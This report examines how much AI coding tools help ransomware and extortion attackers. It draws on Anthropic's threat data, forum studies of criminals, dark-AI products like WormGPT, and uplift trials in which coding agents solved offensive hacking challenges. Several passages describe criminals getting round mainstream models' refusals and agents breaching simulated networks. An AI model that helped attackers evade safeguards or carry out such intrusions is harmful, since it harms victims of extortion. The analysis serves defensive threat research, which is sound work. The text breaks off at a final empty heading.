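There is no reliable estimate of how many extortion attacks use AI-generated code. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides the most detailed figures on what attackers ask models to do. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and classifies 13,873 recorded actions using a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

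Most of these people used AI to prepare. About 67 percent (560 accounts) used it to develop malware, while only 6.5 percent (54 accounts) used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered, as the 3AM attacker did. Four-fifths had used Claude Code, so most had an agent that could have acted for them.

This fits the idea that unreliability holds attackers back during live operations, since they can test code written in advance before depending on it. It could also be that Anthropic blocks live attacks more often than requests for code, or that attackers prefer to run a private model once they are inside a victim's network. The figures also don't clearly show that criminals trust AI more for theft than for encryption. Moving stolen data out of a network made up 2.8 percent of the recorded actions, the same share as "impact", a category that includes encrypting and destroying data.

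Between the first and second halves of the year, the use of AI to find accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9 percent, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6 percent. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent. The rating combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm, and Guru and colleagues stress that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. They also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

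Skill made little difference to how many techniques people attempted. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. This suggests that models let beginners try a wide range of techniques, though asking for help with a technique doesn't mean they made it work.

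These accounts are not a representative sample of criminals. They all used one company's models and all got caught, and Anthropic chose them from a larger number of banned accounts because it had enough detail about their activities. The analysis is therefore better evidence of how attackers use AI than of how many do.

Government agencies have described an increase in AI-enabled attacks without giving a rate. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents, and the FBI warned about AI-enabled attacks in December. Both were referring to cyberattacks in general, so it is unclear how much of the increase involved extortion. It is also unclear how common AI-enabled attacks are, since a doubling could take their share of all attacks from 2 to 4 percent or from 40 to 80 percent.

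### What the 84 percent figure counts

CBS News published a much larger number in October 2026 under the headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. The figure comes from the *Ransomware Risk Report*, a survey commissioned by Semperis, which sells identity security and recovery products. It combines the 40 percent of respondents who reported an AI-based attack with the 44 percent who said that attackers had exploited their own organisation's AI systems. An attacker can manipulate a company's chatbot without using a model to write anything, so more than half of the 84 percent need not involve generated code.

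The survey also counted victims, not attacks. According to THE Journal's *Ransomware Attacks Move Beyond Enterprise Systems to Theaten Employees' Families* (2026), the polling company Censuswide questioned 1,200 IT and security professionals at organisations where ransomware had disrupted business. Semperis says that 84 percent "of attacks" used AI, but 69 percent of its respondents had been targeted more than once in a year. If ten victims each suffered three attacks, and eight of them encountered AI in one of the three, AI would have affected 80 percent of the victims but only 27 percent of the attacks.

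Victims probably can't tell whether their attackers used AI, either. Even Halcyon's specialists were unsure whether AI had helped to write Sicarii's ransomware. A company's IT manager usually has less evidence, perhaps a suspiciously well-written email or an attack that moved unusually fast. Even the 40 percent therefore measures what victims believed about their attackers.

Other answers in the survey suggest that the sample was unusual or that respondents interpreted the questions loosely. Fifty-nine percent of respondents said they had paid a ransom, about three times the rate among Coveware's recent cases. Nineteen percent reported a physical intrusion by the attackers. Only 42 percent listed business disruption among the consequences, although disruption was a condition for taking part.

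In 2025, a working paper from MIT Sloan and the company Safe Security gave a similar number, attributing about 80 percent of ransomware attacks to AI. Security researchers objected that it offered little evidence for this, and MIT took the paper down. Semperis' figure doesn't support the earlier one, because the paper's claim was about attackers' methods, while Semperis also counted attacks on victims' AI systems.

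In *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026), Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security says she has not knowingly analysed fully AI-written malware in her current job, though she sometimes sees scripts that look generated. Kaye works mainly on advertising fraud and admits that finished programs hide much of the evidence, so her experience can't establish how common AI-written malware is in extortion. It does fit the 3AM and Huntress cases, where the model contributed small scripts and commands.

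Much of the help that victims attribute to AI may not involve code. Proofpoint (2026) surveyed 953 security professionals in March and April 2026 and found that 65 percent of organisations affected by ransomware thought AI had made the attacks more effective. Proofpoint emphasised more convincing phishing, impersonation and theft of login details. It sells protection against such attacks, and its respondents, like Semperis', were guessing about AI's role. But if they are right, AI often helps extortionists most before any ransomware runs, when they can usually respond to a failed attempt by sending another email.

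## What do criminals say about AI coding tools?

On open forums, criminals mostly describe AI coding tools as time-savers for people who can already program. Beginners report little success with them, and models sold specifically for crime have a poor reputation. Faulty code is one reason, but users also complain about refusals, usage limits, scams and surveillance. These posts are reasonable evidence about beginners and small-time criminals, but weak evidence about organised ransomware groups, which have little reason to discuss their work publicly.

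### The largest study and its sample

Hughes and colleagues conducted the largest study of these discussions. They used a selection of posts from CrimeBB, a much larger Cambridge Cybercrime Centre database of more than 100 million posts written over more than 15 years. *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, the University of Edinburgh's summary of the research, could give readers the impression that the study covered the whole database.

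They first searched for threads containing words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" or "model", and found 808,526. They then dropped threads that began before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which left 97,895 up to 10 December 2025. Many of these have nothing to do with AI coding. Almost nine-tenths of the original matches were older than ChatGPT, which shows how often words like "model" and "prompt" come up in other conversations.

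Two researchers then analysed 3,203 of the threads. They picked 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 at random across topics. The other 2,603 were the threads that a language model labelled as related to vibe coding or its effects when it sorted all 97,895 (2.7 percent of the total). One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

The researchers warn against relying on this automated classifier. About 80 percent of the threads it picked were relevant, but it was almost always wrong about what kind of discussion they contained. The researchers therefore did not use any of its category totals, including the 106 threads it labelled as accounts of AI helping somebody overcome a barrier.

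They also say that the threads the classifier selected would, alone, give a "wholly misleading characterisation of activity". The classifier found long, detailed conversations about vibe coding because they had asked it to. The random samples showed that other uses of AI were far more common on the forums, mainly in low-level fraud and get-rich-quick schemes. The study can therefore describe users' reported experiences with generated code, but can't estimate what share of criminals had each experience.

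### Who got working code

One user had spent an hour trying ten different scripts from the internet to summarise incoming email, and none did quite what was needed. ChatGPT then wrote one that worked the first time. This is typical of the successes that Hughes and colleagues found, most of which came from people's legitimate jobs or hobby projects. (The researchers reworded the posts they quote, to protect the people who wrote them.)

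In discussions of malware and other criminal software, the users who benefited usually already had some programming ability, and the improvements they described were generic. The researchers found no credible account of a model meaningfully improving the harmful part of a program. Experienced users often mocked those who tried. When one user posted a guide to disguising malware with a model's help, another replied that a security analyst facing malware like that could do a day's work in an hour.

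Beginners had trouble even when they could see that a program had failed. As one user explained in 2024, they often didn't know enough to ask the model for the right fix. Agents have since removed some of this difficulty, but beginners were still complaining in 2026 that they couldn't get anything useful from AI tools.

The alternative for these users is usually a ready-made script. Hughes and colleagues note that developers sell such scripts while they work well and give them away once they become less effective. Beginners with no money are therefore choosing between generated code and these less effective scripts, and many still find the scripts more useful. That supports the premise that criminals have more reliable alternatives, at least for this group, although none of the users ran a proper comparison.

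There is less evidence that criminals hesitate to use untested code. Hughes and colleagues report hesitancy among users in general, but illustrate it with one post from late 2025, whose author was unsure how often an attack would succeed against real targets. An attack can fail against real targets even when its code runs perfectly, so this doubt may not be about unreliable code. Another user's comment, in a discussion of automated websites, is more relevant: "I would not trust anything beyond my own supervision." This user used AI for basic tasks, but copied the code across by hand instead of letting the model change a project unsupervised.

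Some users worried more about losing their own skills than about the quality of the code. One had started using AI for simple, repetitive programming, then came to believe that doing it themselves had kept their skills sharp. The same user thought vibe coding was good enough for scams and phishing, where quality hardly matters. If people who rely on models lose their skills, they will also get worse at finding the models' mistakes, but a forum post can't show how often this happens.

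### More adoption and more complaints in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their search to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads, about 77,000 more than in December 2025. The total grew much faster in this period than before. Some of the increase may come from growth in the database, so it is only a rough sign of rising interest.

From January 2026, forum users adopted Claude for vibe coding on a large scale, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. They mostly used it for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs, such as a website or an administrative tool. The researchers' classifier picked 548 of the 575 threads they read from this later sample. They had warned about this method, which is bound to find talk of vibe coding. However, a simple count of threads that mention Claude also rose rapidly in early 2026, so the increase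 in adoption is probably real.

Complaints about "technical debt", shortcuts that make software harder to change later, also became much more common. One user had predicted the problem in late 2025, calling vibe coding "a ticking time bomb for future headaches". The complaints show that generated code has lasting faults, but they also suggest that it had improved, since people only maintain programs that work well enough to keep.

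Code that is hard to maintain is a bigger problem for someone who runs a service for other criminals than for a data thief, who may use a script once and delete it. The service's software has to keep working for months, and its operator may have to repair it while customers wait. Anthropic described one such operator, a ransomware seller in the UK who apparently couldn't fix the product without Claude.

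Since January 2026, forum users have often announced that they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they couldn't earn anything from it. Others reported falling prices for programming services and less freelance work. Hughes and colleagues conclude that AI coding has become standard on the forums but has not increased profits. A more reliable model would not solve these users' main problem, because their competitors would have it too.

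Attitudes also depend on the forum. AI coding tools are now ordinary on fraud forums but remain controversial on forums where members take pride in programming. Many users there claim they can recognise generated code by its style.

### WormGPT and its successors

Tools sold to criminals as language models without safeguards, known as dark AI, have attracted far more publicity than praise. The best known is WormGPT, whose developer announced it on Hack Forums in March 2023 and began selling it that June. Its advertised features included fast replies, unlimited length, privacy and freedom from censorship, according to *Hype vs. Reality*, Sancho and Ciancaglini's August 2023 review for the security company Trend Micro. A subscription cost €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost €5,000.

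In an interview with Krebs on Security (2023), a news site about cybercrime, WormGPT's developer said that roughly 200 customers had paid. He admitted that the tool had "no difference from any other uncensored AI", though he claimed that its large amount of training data made it stand out. By then he had blocked several subjects, including ransomware, but he was still promising on the forums that it would write malware that most antivirus programs would miss. Sales stopped on 8 August 2023, the day the interview appeared, and the developer blamed bad publicity.

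Hughes and colleagues report that in the second quarter of 2024, people who appeared to be the developers of a well-known criminal chatbot called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said that anyone could get equal or better results from ChatGPT. The researchers don't name the product, but it used GPT-J 6B, the same freely available model as WormGPT.

Other sellers quickly copied the idea. In July 2023 one Telegram channel offered FraudGPT, DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT, the first three for $90 to $110 a month. By August it had removed them all. Sancho and Ciancaglini found no proof that any of them worked. They thought the tools probably passed customers' questions to ChatGPT or Google's Bard through stolen accounts, and considered WormGPT the only likely example of a custom model on Hack Forums.

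In May 2025, a user of the Dread forum described the original WormGPT as a middleman between the customer and ChatGPT, and advised others to avoid tools sold under that name, calling them scams. If the user was right, WormGPT's code was the same quality as ChatGPT's, but by the developer's account it came from a much older and weaker model. Customers could not easily know which they were buying.

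Hughes and colleagues looked for accounts of dark AI in use and found few. Most posts were requests for free access or speculation about how such tools might change hacking. Users who had tried them often said they weren't very useful and couldn't produce usable code without a lot of expert help. The researchers saw no significant evidence that a beginner had used one to build a working tool. Discussion of dark AI has declined since early 2024, as users turned to bypassing the safeguards of mainstream models.

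The supply of new products also slowed for a time. *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*, published by Sophos in January 2025, found only three new examples in a year, compared with ten in Sophos' 2023 review. One had a broken download link, another was apparently unfinished, and a forum user dismissed the third as no different from normal ChatGPT.

New sellers revived the WormGPT name in September 2025, advertising WormGPT 4 at $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access. Unit 42 counted 571 subscribers to the WormGPT 4 Telegram channel. KawaiiGPT, a free rival, had more than 500 registered users by its own count. These numbers probably include researchers, journalists and people who were just curious, so they don't show how many criminals used either tool for an attack.

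Unit 42, which sells security services, tested both tools and presented them as a serious threat that lets beginners carry out attacks that once required skill. It called a ransomware script from WormGPT 4 functional but did not report trying to restore any files. The test shows what a specialist could get from the tool in a demonstration, so it is not comparable to the user reviews that Hughes and colleagues read, which came from people who wanted to use the results.

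### Complaints that have nothing to do with faulty code

A second forum study helps to separate unreliable code from other reasons for disliking AI tools. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) analysed 163 threads from 21 forums, written between January and July 2025. The researchers worked with Flare, a company that monitors criminal forums, and its AI search tool returned 12,707 threads. They reviewed a summary of each and discarded those that were irrelevant or out of scope, such as long lists of free AI tools.

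By their count, 17.6 percent of conversations focused on concerns about AI. In half of these (8.8 percent of all conversations), users doubted its real value. The others covered the declining quality of forum posts, the risk of exposure to police, and outright rejection of AI. The 8.8 percent also includes users who thought the claims about AI hacking were exaggerated, so it doesn't measure complaints about faulty code alone.

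The table below combines the complaints from both studies and considers whether more reliable code would remove them.

| Complaint | What users reported | Would more reliable code help? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | Models make many mistakes and call on functions that don't exist | Yes | Dupont and colleagues |
| Refusals | Ways around mainstream models' safeguards soon stop working | No | Hughes and colleagues |
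| Cost | Users quickly reach their usage limits and look for cheap accounts | Partly, because they would need fewer attempts | Hughes and colleagues |
| Scams | Sellers take money for access to Claude that they can't provide | No | Hughes and colleagues |
| Surveillance | AI companies and sellers of criminal tools may monitor what users type | No | Dupont and colleagues |
| Lack of income | Finished projects don't make money | No | Hughes and colleagues |

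Refusals can also lead to faulty code, because a criminal refused by a leading model may switch to an open-weight model on a private computer. Hughes and colleagues describe the open models that forum users ran this way as generally much slower and of far lower quality. In June 2025, a user of the Russian-language forum XSS complained that people who recommended open models would never get even 1 percent of what commercial models offered.

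Some of the unreliability that criminals report therefore results from avoiding safeguards. This effect has probably shrunk since 2025, at least for the small jobs that open-weight models can now do nearly as well as the leading models.

Scams can also damage the reputation of AI tools for reasons unrelated to the quality of their code. A buyer may pay for a supposedly custom model and receive nothing, or receive ordinary ChatGPT at a higher price. In April 2025, somebody promoted a tool called Nytheon AI on XSS. A reader compared the advert to a press release for software that doesn't exist and said that the tool's website appeared to be down.

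However, reliability affects what some criminals will buy. Dupont and colleagues found a few sellers who used AI's bad reputation to promote their own products. One, also on XSS, assured buyers that the software was robust and already tested in real use, unlike flimsy AI-generated programs. Sellers would have little reason to make this comparison if buyers didn't care whether AI had written the code.

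### How much criminals talk about AI

AI makes up a small share of discussion on the forums that researchers have measured. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched nine communities on Dread, a forum on the anonymity network Tor, for 32 terms related to AI. The terms appeared in 0.40 percent of 67,976 posts and 0.27 percent of 305,048 comments from February 2018 to January 2026.

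One hacking community accounted for 62 percent of the matches, but matches made up only 1.04 percent of its content. The communities for exploiting banks and laundering money had eight matches between them. WormGPT, FraudGPT and similar names appeared 109 times across the collection.

The low percentages understate current interest, since the collection begins almost five years before ChatGPT's release and more than 92 percent of the matches came after it. The search could also have missed a lot, because its terms didn't include "vibe coding" or the word "AI" by itself. But they did include "deepfake", whose 218 matches are not evidence of interest in coding.

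Other counts are also low. Sophos found fewer than 150 posts about language models in a year on one prominent Russian-language forum, compared with more than 1,000 about cryptocurrency. Hughes and colleagues used software to group their threads by subject and identified 11 AI-related topics, none of which had more than 100 threads in any month. But the software failed to assign a topic to 44 percent of threads on a set of boards about AI, so the monthly counts leave out some discussion.

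People may use AI more than the small share of posts suggests, because they seldom discuss tools they take for granted. In Dread's hacking community, posts about AI attracted no more comments than other posts. Sundriyal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI has become routine there. They also say they can't tell from their data why AI rarely comes up in the communities closest to actual fraud. Criminals there may have little use for it, may not have adopted it yet, or may not discuss their methods in public.

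### What silence on a forum can mean

A criminal who finds a profitable way to use AI has good reason to keep it private, since competitors could copy it and security companies could learn to stop it. Dupont and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study. Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge it, but they would still expect to see guides, services and advertisements based on AI tools if the tools worked well for crime. They argue that AI is fashionable, that sellers could use it to promote products, and that anyone who showed others a repeatable way to gain skills would win status.

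The researchers did see such signs where AI was clearly useful. Forum users shared advice on using it to fill websites with text, run social media bots and conduct romance scams, but the researchers found almost no discussion of using it to run or expand ransomware operations. This makes their reply fairly convincing for methods that people would want to teach or sell.

This argument is less convincing for a ransomware group that writes software for its own use, because the group profits from victims and doesn't need to sell its method to other forum users. The open forums that Hughes and colleagues studied reveal nothing about such groups. Dupont and colleagues partly address this limitation by including XSS, Exploit and RAMP, which vet their members or require an invitation, and they found similar scepticism there. But their study is much smaller and ended in July 2025, before the surge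 in adoption that Hughes and colleagues observed.

Sellers may also have reason to hide their use of AI if buyers associate generated code with poor quality. Researchers who read an advertisement that doesn't mention AI would see an ordinary product. Anthropic could tell that the UK seller's ransomware depended on Claude because it could see the seller's account, which forum researchers can't.

Hughes and colleagues interpret two declines in discussion differently, which shows how ambiguous a decline can be. Discussion of using AI to write articles was heavy soon after ChatGPT's release and then steadily declined. Users had shared successful strategies earlier, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that discussion may have declined because the methods worked and people no longer needed to discuss them. Discussion of dark AI also declined, but they don't treat that as a sign of success, because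 users had mostly asked for access to it or complained about it. This is a sensible way to judge, but it depends on how researchers interpret the posts rather than on how many there are.

People's reports of their own use can also be wrong. Hughes and colleagues cite a study from early 2025 in which software developers thought AI tools made them more productive, but they took 19 percent longer to finish their work. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at judging their own productivity.

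Sceptics can be biased too. A programmer on Dread wrote in April 2025 that AI "still generates trash/unsafe code" and that good malware still needed advanced knowledge. The same person said that skilled people had produced working AI-written malware in hundreds of cases, then wondered whether these doubts were really an attempt to protect a job. Skilled programmers on the forums are the best judges there of generated code, but they also have the most to lose if beginners no longer need them.

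Some of the posts may not come from criminals. Security companies and police plant analysts on the forums, and these analysts have to post regularly to seem genuine. Dupont and colleagues suggest that the authorities could also spread stories about criminal AI tools exposing their users. Doing so would create some of the bad reputation that later researchers measured.

Company records show activity that forum users barely mention. About two-thirds of the banned accounts that Anthropic analysed had used its models to develop malware, in a period that overlaps with all three academic studies. This doesn't contradict the users who said the code was poor, but it shows that many people were trying to develop malware with the models.

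Forum posts probably also make failure among beginners look more common than it is, because people have more reason to post when a generated program won't run and they need help than when it works.

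## How much do language models help attackers in controlled studies?

In trials, 2025 chatbots did little to help people finish a simulated attack, though they seem to have helped beginners get started. By April 2026, coding agents could solve the same challenges with almost no human help. Both results come from exercises in which an attacker can easily see whether the code has worked. None of the trials isolated the effect of faulty code, and none tested whether ransomware lets victims recover their files.

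### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers give everyone the same task, randomly choose who may use a model, and compare the two groups' results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't. For example, Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* describes a 2026 hacking competition in which 17 of the top 25 teams included AI agents. If strong teams are more likely to bring agents, teams with agents will do better on average even if the agents don't help.

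In a competition called NeuroGrid, about 73 percent of teams with AI agents finished at least one challenge, compared with 46 percent of human-only teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* suggests that this may be the largest controlled dataset of its kind. But the organisers didn't assign teams to use AI at random, so nobody can tell how much of the 27-point gap was due to the agents.

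Random assignment doesn't stop participants from cheating, which can make a trial understate how much a model helps. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 experts who had run uplift trials or were running them. One worried about cheating because anyone in the group without AI can open a chatbot in another window. Suppose a model raises the success rate on a task from 30 to 50 percent, but a quarter of the group without AI secretly uses it. That group's success rate will then be 35 percent, and the trial will show an uplift of 15 points instead of 20.

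Researchers also can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals as stand-ins. A stand-in has a few hours and no fear of arrest, while a criminal may have months and a strong financial motive. Experience with AI matters too. Another expert expected little uplift among people who had never used a chatbot, but thought they might succeed after six months of practice.

### Why an insignificant result doesn't mean zero

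Suppose 80 people attempt an exercise with a model and 80 without one, and 40 percent of the first group finish, compared with 30 percent of the second. The model seems to have raised the completion rate by 10 percentage points, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size between groups this small. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from a 5-point drop to a 25-point rise.

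Because that range includes zero, the result is not statistically significant. It doesn't show that the model had no effect, since the data are consistent with both a large benefit and a small harm. Even if the true effect were exactly 10 points, a trial of this size would produce a significant result only about a quarter of the time. To raise that to 80 percent, the researchers would need about 350 people in each group. The median trial that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts had 110 participants in total.

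When almost everybody fails, even a statistically insignificant result limits how much the model could have raised the success rate. If none of 80 people with a model finish a task, the true success rate for people like them is probably below 4 percent, so the model can't have raised it by much. That is fairly good evidence that the model wasn't enough for them to finish in the time they had, although it may have brought them closer.

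Either kind of result applies only to the method of attack the researchers chose. One of the experts warned that finding no uplift for one way of causing harm doesn't rule out uplift for others.

### RAND's trial with chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to test how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants worked on three attack chains, each a sequence of challenges that made up a complete simulated operation. The challenges involved network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

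Half of the participants had access to AI models, which they used as chatbots. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of them were leading models at some point in 2025.

Access to AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a chain. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. For those chains, the trial is reasonable evidence that a 2025 chatbot could not enable a person of modest skill to complete a whole operation in a day's work.

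The results for the easiest chain are harder to interpret. AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background, but splitting the participants by skill leaves small groups. If half of the participants were novices, about 40 novices would have had AI and 40 would not, and the margin of error for the novices' gain would have been around 20 points in either direction. The difference between the two gains is even less certain, because both estimates are uncertain. Aguirre and colleagues accordingly say there is limited evidence that novices gain more.

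AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it improved their work throughout. Early progress alone earns an extortionist no money, but a beginner who gets that far might buy the missing parts from other criminals, which the participants couldn't do.

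Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. These figures also exclude everyone who failed, which weakens the comparison. If AI helped some slow participants finish instead of giving up, their long times would make AI look less helpful than it was.

### Refusals, wrong answers and lack of skill

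A participant using AI could fail because the model refused to help, because its answer was wrong, or because the answer was right but the participant couldn't use it. All three lower the completion rate equally, but more reliable code would help criminals avoid only the failures caused by wrong answers.

According to RAND's key findings, half of the participants with AI access had at least one request refused, and 40 percent of those people needed three or more follow-ups (roughly 16 people, or about a fifth of everyone with access). The key findings include no comparable figure for wrong answers or faulty code, so the weak uplift is not evidence that unreliable code held people back.

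How often a model refuses requests can also change during a trial. An expert working on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more often after an update, although it was nominally the same model. In a trial lasting several months, like RAND's, early and late participants may in effect use different models.

Researchers can separate the causes of failure by reading what the models told people. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) did this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* for a 2025 biology trial in which 153 novices worked with either AI or the internet alone. The two groups' overall success rates did not differ significantly. The transcripts showed that the models had often given the novices bad advice, though some people had attributed the result to the novices' lack of hands-on experience.

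At one planning step that required no hands-on skill, the original analysis counted 56 of 60 people with AI as choosing correctly, but their notebooks showed that only 29 had ended up with a plan that could have worked. The additional mistakes were silent errors that even the researchers running the trial had missed.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes. They also found that the 2025 models performed much worse on badly written questions, so a beginner's lack of skill and a model's errors aren't entirely separate causes of failure. A person who doesn't know what to ask gets more wrong answers and is less able to recognise them. The same may be true of hacking, but nobody can infer from a biology trial how many of RAND's participants failed for this reason.

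### Novices with model-written code

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller experiment that Che, Poveda and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, looked at generated code directly. "Script kiddie" is hackers' slang for a low-skilled attacker who relies on other people's programs. In the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, some with code written by mid-2025 models and the others with only the internet. The researchers counted how many steps of each task a participant completed.

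Attempts with generated code got 0.88 steps further on average (95 percent interval 0.16 to 1.71). The difference is statistically significant, but the true benefit could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly two steps.

The novices with code also completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If the code had made no difference, one group or the other would still lead in at least seven tasks about 7 percent of the time, so this count is suggestive but not strong evidence by itself.

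In a second analysis, Che and colleagues measured the effect separately for each of the eight tasks and then combined the results. The combined figure was 0.59, which is roughly the chance that a random attempt with generated code gets further than a random attempt without it, so 0.5 would mean no difference. The interval ran from 0.46 to 0.72, so the result was not significant, probably because eight tasks are too few. In both analyses, attempts with generated code tended to get further, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

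Weaker participants seemed to benefit most. Among people who worked both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 percent of the gap to the top performers. Some of this improvement could be chance, because people who do unusually badly on one attempt tend to do better on the next, whatever help they have.

The experiment suggests that the code was useful despite its faults, even to people who were probably bad at repairing it. This is hard to reconcile with complaints from beginners on criminal forums that they get little from AI tools, although forum users are usually describing attempts to build something that makes money, which is much harder than completing one more step.

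The experiment also doesn't show how much the faults held novices back. To measure that, Che and colleagues would have needed a third group of novices whose code an expert had already checked and corrected. If that group had got three steps further than the internet group, for example, faults and confusing code would have held the language model group back by about two steps. If it had got only one step further, correcting the code would have made little difference.

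### The same challenges with coding agents

RAND's first trial was out of date by the time it appeared in May 2026. A month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, had solved all the same challenges in under an hour each. Model use cost less than $20 in total. Human participants had almost never solved the harder challenges, even with a chatbot and eight hours.

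The researchers gave simple instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. A person mostly watched, and stepped in when a process got stuck.

Part of the improvement probably came from removing the person between the model and the computer. A beginner with a chatbot can misread a result, describe it badly to the model or give up after a few failures, while an agent reads the result directly and tries again.

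The models had also improved. Because Sperisen and colleagues changed the model and the way of using it at the same time, their results don't show how much each contributed. They could find out by running one of the 2025 models as an agent and giving human participants one of the 2026 models as a chatbot. If the old model did well as an agent, that would suggest it could have corrected many of its earlier faults had it seen them.

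The challenges also suit this way of working because they were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player usually proves success by finding a piece of hidden text on the target. An agent can therefore check whether it has finished. Faults waste some time and a little money, but they seldom make the agent stop early by mistake.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. This is plausible but goes slightly beyond what they tested. The follow-up had no new human participants, so it measured what agents can do but not how much they help novices. The researchers who ran the agents knew the subject and may have been better than a novice at noticing when an agent was stuck. One agent also built on progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which made its run easier than a fresh attempt.

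The targets also had known weaknesses, and nobody was watching them or trying to stop the attack. Under these conditions, an agent that needs twenty tries does as well as one that needs two, but in a real attack the slower agent is more likely to be caught. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders to future tests, and note that AI may be helping defenders too.

Tests have since become harder in at least one respect. In December 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network on their own. The UK AI Security Institute had hardened the network and had not planted a route for an attacker to find. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) identifies the models as GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra. RAND's challenges are therefore a poor guide to the limits of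 current models, which can do more than solve exercises with known weaknesses.

### Do skilled programmers save time?

For a criminal who can already program, the value of generated code is mostly the time it saves, minus the time spent checking and repairing it. Trials of legitimate programmers are the best available evidence of how much time it saves overall, though they are less conclusive than they once seemed.

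Hughes and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which developers worked more slowly with AI tools. The trial timed experienced open-source developers on whole tasks, so the slowdown includes time spent checking and correcting the code.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as unreliable. Tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI for developers who had also taken part in the first trial, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For newly recruited developers, tasks took an estimated 4 percent less time. Neither estimate is statistically significant.

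The true time saving is probably larger. Many developers declined to join because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI, and they are likely to be the people who benefit most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who was willing to take part. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time they spent on each task. Becker and colleagues think that AI was probably saving developers more time in early 2026 than a year before, but they can't say how much.

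In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much either model helps in total. The comparison is still useful for studying crime, because a criminal's alternative to a new model is often an older one. But the task favours AI, because anyone can time a program to check whether it has become faster.

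Studies of people working alone on a fixed task also leave out code review by colleagues. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding assistants and agents both increased the amount of coding programmers got done, but firms' output of finished software rose by less. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and early adopters may have differed from the other firms in other ways, but its detailed records make it good evidence that checking takes up some of the time agents save.

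A ransomware developer who reviews code as carefully as these firms do would also lose some of the time saved. Skipping the review saves more time but passes the faults on to affiliates and victims.

### Recovery is still untested

None of these trials tested whether ransomware lets victims recover their files. RAND's exercises measured whether an attacker could complete an intrusion, and the programming studies measured time and output on legitimate work. A fault that matters to a victim might appear weeks after an exercise like RAND's would have ended. JADEPUFFER's first agent got into its target and encrypted the records it found, which would have counted as a success in an exercise that stopped there.

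Researchers could study this kind of fault without building anything harmful. They could ask novices to make an ordinary backup program with a model's help, then test whether it restores every file intact on unfamiliar computers. They could give another group an established backup program to see whether the generated code is less reliable, and by how much.

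## How long is unreliability likely to hold attackers back?

Unreliable code will probably stop being a major obstacle to break-ins and data theft within about a year, even for novices, provided they use agents. It is likely to remain an obstacle for longer, perhaps into 2028, when people who can't check the code they generate try to extort victims by encrypting their files. It will probably last longest for agents that nobody supervises. The order of these changes is more certain than the dates, which depend on a trend measured on legitimate software. Criminals' incomes may grow much less than the reliability of their code, because most victims already refuse to pay.

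### How earlier forecasts turned out

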